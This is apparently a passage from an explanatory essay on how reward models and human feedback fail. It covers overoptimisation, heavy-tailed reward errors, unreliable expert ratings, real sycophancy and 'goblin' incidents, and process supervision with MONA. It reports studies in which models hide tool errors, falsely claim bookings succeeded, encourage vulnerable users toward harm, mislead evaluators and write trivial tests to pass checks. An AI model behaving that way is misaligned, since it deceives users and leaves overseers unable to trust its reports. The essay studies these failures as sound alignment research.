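Rewording provides a cleaner test because it leaves the correct ranking unchanged. *reWordBench* (2025) applies such changes to existing test examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes 28 of them, including paraphrasing and converting the text to speech and back. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and some did much worse than chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult part of RewardBench.

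Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried to prepare reward models for new prompts in general. Their method gives extra weight to the examples in each batch that the model currently predicts worst. This improved average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, most clearly on reasoning. But the method can only reweight examples that people have already judged, so it prepares a model for a different mixture of known problems and offers less protection when the agent encounters something new, such as a compound that nobody has made.

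These studies suggest that under passive shift, reward models usually remain better than guessing on new subjects, but particular changes in wording or instructions can make them worse than guessing. Their benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well they will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model could give significantly worse results if it came from a different family of language models than the agent it was training.

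### Training against a fixed reward model

Researchers saw the effects of training-induced shift in video games before they measured them in language models. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the scores. Their reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per run between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. Normally, the researchers kept updating the model with new comparisons while the agent trained.

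In a separate test, researchers froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Leike and colleagues report that the agent's score according to the frozen model rose during training while its score in the actual game plummeted. The same model had trained a successful agent while it was still receiving updates. The new agent found different behaviour that the model overrated, and without further updates this error went uncorrected.

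Leike and colleagues recommend keeping people in the loop to notice and penalise such behaviour. That works in a video game because a person can see that the agent is playing badly. It is less clear that a chemist could see that an agent is handling an unfamiliar compound badly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how performance changes as training goes on. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses that scored well on a proxy, or trained a model to produce them, and checked the gold score.

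The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the true score under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d=2.5$, where it has risen by 1.25, and returns to its starting level at $d=5$. The KL divergence for this method is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the score peaks at about 1,400 samples and would return to its starting level at about 200 billion. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more gently,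 but it also eventually turns down.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

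The formulas also give an estimate of the benefit of fresh feedback. If people retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals, the final score should rise by $\beta d\ln k$. With the same illustrative values and $d=10$, one round of reinforcement learning gives a score of 5.4, and four rounds would raise that score by 2.8. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, but $\beta$ could grow if each round brings the agent to situations that people judge less well.

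Using a gold model made these measurements possible, but it left out any difference between what a human judge prefers and what is actually good. That difference could make overoptimisation worse. The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture, so they may have had more errors in common than a reward model and a person would. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues advised caution about applying their formulas to more capable systems.

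The same pattern appears in training methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a recent example using written marking criteria, or rubrics. The researchers trained one model on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. Its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its score under the training criteria climbed to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In both cases, an engineer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress. For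 this reason, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing the agent with measures not used in its training.

### How much more data would help

If errors in the reward model cause the decline, collecting more comparisons should postpone it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

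$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that engineers allow between the new policy and the old one. When $K$ is small, it limits the gain, and further training helps. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the data limits the gain, and further training risks overoptimisation.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

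The researchers tested the formula over this range. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score when the preferences contained no random errors, and about 95% when random errors flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact square root is less certain than the general finding of steeply diminishing returns.

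The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's and follows a normal distribution. Because of the independence assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses that people did not compare, whereas real reward models generalise. The experiments allowed for generalisation and still showed slow growth, but they tested selection among existing responses and did not train a policy. They also used a fixed set of comparisons. Choosing new comparisons in response to the agent's latest behaviour, as in the Atari experiments, might make each one more informative.

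### Why the true score can fall

Random errors alone would make training less effective without making the agent worse. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model in which the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true gain is then a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

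If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent improvement is real, however hard the engineers optimise. This cannot explain the fall in their experiments, which they attribute mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers might always be better among the responses that people compared. A proxy that learns to reward length will keep rewarding it even when answers are far too long.

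*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified another possible cause, which depends on how often extreme errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper splits the reward into true usefulness plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

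How well a KL penalty can restrain the agent depends on whether the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose they are, and the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. The original policy then produces an output overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a million attempts. A new policy that does so in 1% of attempts gains more than 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Larger errors allow the same gain with even less divergence. The original policy produces an output overrated by more than a million points once in a trillion attempts. A policy that does so once in 100,000 attempts also gains more than 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The agent still behaves normally almost all the time, so its usefulness and the KL penalty barely change.

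With a light tail, this strategy requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $e^{-t}$, both versions need a KL divergence of about 10 to gain about 10 points.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy that are no more useful than it. Whether training would find such policies depends on the details of the algorithm, and capping the reward would rule them out. When the errors are light-tailed, the researchers proved, more reassuringly, that usefulness grows without limit as engineers relax the KL penalty. This result requires usefulness to have no upper bound and the errors to be independent of it. They acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, as the example of answer length illustrates.

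To find out which case applies to real models, the study tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random and ordinary texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. The study also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have gained about 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. The extreme failure therefore does not seem to affect these two models, but the experiment measured the distribution of scores, which is only indirect evidence about errors, and it did not cover agents acting over long tasks. Sampling can also miss the very rare errors that matter here.

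### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward error can also go unnoticed in tests and reach a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why several generations of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

The first clue came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

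OpenAI applied this reward only to training examples with the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those examples, they increased by almost the same proportion in examples without the personality. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit, because engineers reused some of the model's outputs as examples for it to imitate. It found many passages containing creature words in the training data for GPT-5.5.

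This is good evidence that a reward caused the habit, although how the habit spread is less certain. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons, so this may not be a failure of that method. But it shows that a faulty reward in one situation can affect behaviour in others where the reward never applied. The error was also unusually easy to investigate, because people can easily recognise out-of-place mentions of goblins and a program can count them. Even so, finding the cause took months. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 also tended to mention goblins, the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

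## How reliable is human feedback on unfamiliar or difficult work?

Even a perfect model of the chemists' judgements would reproduce their mistakes. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random, with different chemists making different ones, or systematic, with most chemists making the same ones.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Suppose chemists compare two pieces of routine work, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. A majority vote of 11 chemists is then right 92% of the time, and a vote of 101 is almost always right. Now suppose the chemists compare ten-year forecasts, and most of them falsely believe that materials with smooth surfaces last longer. When this belief favours the worse forecast, each chemist picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority vote of 11 is then right 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 only 2%.

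The same thing happens to a reward model fitted to many such comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people prefer the better piece of work 70% of the time, it scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ points higher than the worse one. Random mistakes shrink this difference but don't reverse the order. If people prefer the better forecast only 40% of the time, the difference is $\ln(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$ points, so the reward model scores the worse forecast higher. An agent that trains on these scores will learn to recommend smooth materials, so a mistake that once affected a few comparisons may then affect most of the agent's work.

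### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

When experts disagree, they may be making random mistakes or applying different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had written to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

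The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It was 0.27 over all eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb. It ranged from 0.30 for active listening to 0.09 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system.

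If $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For three raters and $\rho=0.269$, this gives 0.525, the figure the study reports. Nine psychiatrists would be enough to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent under the same rule of thumb. Ratings of boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level.

Even a stable average may not be meaningful, though. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Neither was careless. A panel of 32 would produce a stable average, but it would depend on how many members held each view.

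The psychiatrists would disagree less if they compared answers instead of rating them, because a comparison cancels out a rater's general strictness. But the strict psychiatrist gave both answers a 2 for boundaries in 85% of all possible pairs, which leaves a reward model little to learn from.

The three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest, and three psychiatrists can't represent their whole profession. Each rated every answer only once, so the study didn't measure how consistently they would rate the same answer.

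The study measured agreement, not accuracy. Three psychiatrists who agreed could all be wrong, and the effects of an answer may take months to appear. "There's no blood test for a good response," one psychiatrist said. The chemists' ten-year forecasts have the same problem.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

Judges who share a standard can still misjudge an agent's work if they don't see what it did. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described a hypothetical assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

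*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In one example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts one more point because it leaves the user uninformed. The user judges the work only from the log.

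Suppose half of all attempts to install CUDA fail. If the agent reports a failure, the user sees the error and values the work at $1-5=-4$. If the agent hides the failure, the log contains only the message that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the agent had stopped without trying to install CUDA. The user thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. Stopping would be worth 1 and a hidden failure $-5$, so the user values the log at $0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$.

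| What the agent does | Value of a success | True value of a failure | User's value for a failure | True average | Average as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this user's judgements therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although the user would prefer to know about them. This can happen even when the user suspects a hidden failure. If a hidden failure scores $r$ points lower than a visible one, the agent gains from hiding it whenever the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r=1$, the user has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honesty scores higher.

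Too much suspicion can instead teach the agent to attempt things that will probably fail, just to prove that it isn't hiding anything. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. A user who is 90% suspicious values the resulting log at $0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-5)=-4.4$. Trying to install CUDA and reporting the result has a higher average value, $0.1\times 11+0.9\times(-4)=-2.5$, so the agent learns to attempt the installation.

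Lang and colleagues call the two faults *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes its work look better than it is, and *overjustification*, where it gives up real value to make a good impression. They proved that if training on partial observations produces a policy that is not truly the best, it shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, and that judges choose between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, based on the value they expect each log to have.

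They also show that the problem disappears if the judge reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. For instance, if the agent in the table always hides its failures, the user should be certain that a log with only the driver message means a failure, and should value it at $-5$. The researchers describe this case as unrealistic. It is least realistic for an agent that is unfamiliar or that training keeps changing, because the user has no record from which to judge how suspicious to be.

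### Working out what the judge believed

Lang and colleagues suggest correcting for the judge's beliefs. Suppose the engineers know that the user finds the two explanations of the log equally likely, and have learned from other cases that stopping after the drivers is worth 1. If $x$ is the value of a hidden failure, the user's score of $-2$ is the average of 1 and $x$, so $0.5\times 1+0.5x=-2$ and $x=-5$. The engineers can then penalise hidden failures correctly, even though the user never knowingly saw one.

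The researchers tried a version of this in four small simulations. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table, where the log of a successful CUDA installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed fits that feedback equally well, and an agent trained on it learns to suppress errors. The researchers proved that when feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

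Nobody could write down a chemist's beliefs about every possible sequence of 500 steps. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of a smaller set of features, such as whether a material is durable. If feature $i$ is worth $R_i$ to the judge, is really present to the extent $\lambda_i$, and seems to the judge to be present to the extent $\epsilon_i$, then

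$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i\qquad\qquad \text{judged value}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

Suppose a chemist thinks one material is conductive but not durable and scores it 2, then thinks a second is both conductive and durable and scores it 7. Durability must be worth 5 points. If the second material is in fact not durable, the engineers can correct its score to 2. But if the chemist had believed that every conductive material was also durable, the engineers could learn from the scores only that the two features together are worth 7.

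To make this correction, the engineers need to know whether the material is durable, and with a new compound it's possible that nobody knows. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build the model of the judge's beliefs from large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

### Checking programs and long records

Judges may also lack the time or skill to check work they can see in full. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups checked the work of small models, with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning.

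The researchers used three rewards. For the passages, one reward model learned from human judgements on the same task, and another from the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. There were too few human judgements of the programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

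| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, same-task judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved more of its work, but that work was hardly more often correct. When the reward was learned from judgements of the same task, the evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since the students checking programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model defended wrong answers about the passages with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read,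 and some passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often.

A later review casts serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

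The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The error rates from before reinforcement learning are probably more reliable, because the reported bugs concern the training. At that stage, people with a few minutes per item misjudged 31% of the programs and more than 40% of the answers about passages. Even a few minutes per item would be too slow for a dense reward. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each step would need 83 hours to judge one 500-step project. At five seconds per step, about the pace of the raters who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues, judging the project would take 42 minutes, but hardly anyone could check a difficult piece of chemistry in five seconds.

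Records of what an agent did are harder to check than single programs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users who approve many of these requests stop paying close attention to them. According to work by Dhanorkar and colleagues cited in the review, experienced software developers often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The developers studied were also more likely to rely too heavily on the agent when the programming language was new to them.

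These shortcuts produce systematic errors, because many supervisors take the same ones and an agent can learn to exploit them. Mitchell and colleagues add that supervisors lose skill as they hand over more work, so their judgement may be worst when the agent most needs correcting. Their position paper explains why supervisors miss errors, but it contains no new measurements, so it is weaker evidence of how many they miss.

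### Training an agent to please its users

Unlike paid evaluators, who are at least trying to find the right answer, users who rate a chatbot may simply reward what they like to hear. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to developers, which makes them attractive for training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the effects of training on such ratings. Language models played the users, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a small model on the ratings it received. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

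In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. As in Lang and colleagues' example, both tactics hide a failure from someone who sees only part of the work.

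In another setting, users told the model that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement and others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else good advice. Even if it did this with every such user, an inspector who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

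The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Removing conversations that an AI judge rated harmful worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it, but they can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they gave the vulnerable users background descriptions that implied they were gullible, which made them easier to identify than real people might be. There is also some evidence from real users. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less matched to reality,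 and the users rated those conversations favourably.

Training on human approval can also reward vague or misleading language that stops short of manipulation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

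The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

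OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account can't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

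OpenAI's tests did not prevent the update's release. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval had the same weakness as the ratings in the training reward, so it was a poor check on that reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

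### What people can judge well

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Leike and colleagues' proposal to train agents with learned rewards assumes that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate a result than to achieve it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that $83\times 97=8{,}051$. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons of short clips, collected in less than an hour. The raters didn't need to know how to control the robot's joints, because a backflip is easy to recognise.

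In both examples, the judge can see everything that matters and check it quickly. A program that fails on one rare input is harder to judge, because confirming that a program has no such fault may take as much skill as writing it. The chemists' work includes both kinds of task. They can see whether a pellet has cracked, even in a compound nobody has made before, but not whether it will last ten years.

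People also have information that the model lacks. A traveller knows whether the hotel suited them, and a patient knows facts about their own life that none of the three psychiatrists could see. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Before the GPT-4o update was released, OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the automatic evaluations had missed, but the company gave their doubts too little weight. After the release, it needed only two days of monitoring early use, including what users were saying, to conclude that the update was not working as intended.

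Better access to the facts can make the same judges more reliable. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easy judgements based on partial information with a few laborious ones based on everything the agent did. In the CUDA example, suppose engineers fully inspect a random share $q$ of the attempts that leave only the driver message in the log. If they score each hidden failure they find at its true value of $-5$, hiding a failure scores an average of $-5q-2(1-q)$, compared with $-4$ for reporting it. Reporting scores higher only if they inspect more than two-thirds of these attempts. If they score each hidden failure they find at $-100$, inspecting just over 2% is enough. Inspection works here because an engineer who looks at the computer can tell whether CUDA is installed, but it would not work for the ten-year forecasts.

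## Is it safer to reward each step than the final result?

*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result of a piece of work, while *process supervision* rewards its steps. In the battery project, an agent under outcome supervision gets its reward only after the battery is tested. Under process supervision, chemists score each choice of compound, measurement and temperature on its merits. A chemist who can't judge a ten-year forecast may still be able to judge whether the agent chose a sensible furnace temperature.

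Credit assignment methods derive their step-by-step signals from the final result, so these signals don't count as process supervision. If the agent tampers with an instrument at step 250 and this makes the battery pass, those methods give credit to the tampering.

Process supervision might be safer because a small step is easier to check than a whole project. The checking still has to be very accurate, because a chemist who judges 99% of steps correctly will misjudge about five in a project of 500. Process supervision might also remove the agent's reason to pursue long plans that the chemists don't understand. That benefit depends on how engineers use the step rewards in training, and the early experiments did not test it.

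### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using school arithmetic problems. They measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model gave a wrong final answer, and had people check the reasoning behind its correct answers. In one case the model gave the correct number of face masks someone used, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

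Some versions of the model learned from final answers alone. Others learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which the researchers counted as process supervision. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
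| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as rewarding each step, but more faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the top row would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

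When a reward model was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be correct, its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. When they trained a model against this kind of reward model instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

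In mathematics, rewarding correct answers also discourages wrong steps, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. This may not hold in other fields, where a bad step, such as manipulating a user, can improve the measured result. Process supervision did not clearly help on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers tested their models on algebra from another dataset, all the models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, regardless of the type of supervision.

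In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI then tried harder competition problems with many more labels. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so 20 steps at 95% each would score 0.36. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems.

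On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

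In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions to get high scores, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models fail most seriously under that kind of training.

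Checking steps in mathematics now takes far fewer resources. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter step checker trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only by their outcomes. It scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, and beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) left open whether such skills carry over to medicine, law or biology, because errors in those fields are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

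### How a scheme can pay when every step is scored

Suppose the agent writes a procedure for testing its pellets at step 100, and the robot uses that procedure to test a pellet at step 300. The chemists give a strict procedure 0.8 and a lenient one 0.7. They rate the lenient one that highly because they don't notice that it would pass bad pellets. At step 300, the pellet scores 0.5 under the strict procedure and 0.9 under the lenient one.

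Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards together. The strict procedure leads to a total of 1.3 and the lenient one to 1.6, so the agent learns to write lenient procedures, even though the chemists scored both steps and preferred the strict procedure.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an agent getting a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. It proposes a two-part remedy, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

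The myopic part trains each action only on its own reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. The lenient procedure now earns 0.7 and the strict one 0.8, so the agent learns to write strict procedures. The 0.9 at step 300 affects only what the agent learns to do at step 300.

On its own, this would produce a shortsighted agent. Reading a paper earns nothing at the time, so the agent would have no reason to read one. The other part of the method therefore adds an approval reward, in which an overseer estimates how much the action improves the project's prospects. The agent's objective changes from the expression on the left to the one on the right:

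$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{later rewards}\big]\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. The approval replaces the value function, but the forecast comes from the chemists' understanding rather than the agent's experience of what led to high rewards. The agent can still learn to carry out a long project one approved step at a time.

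Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to choose actions for their effect on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the current action look better than it is. The proof also doesn't rule out schemes, since the agent might stumble on one or have learned to scheme in earlier training.

### Three experiments with short-sighted training

The researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each experiment, so the only difference was whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

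In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The starting point was artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

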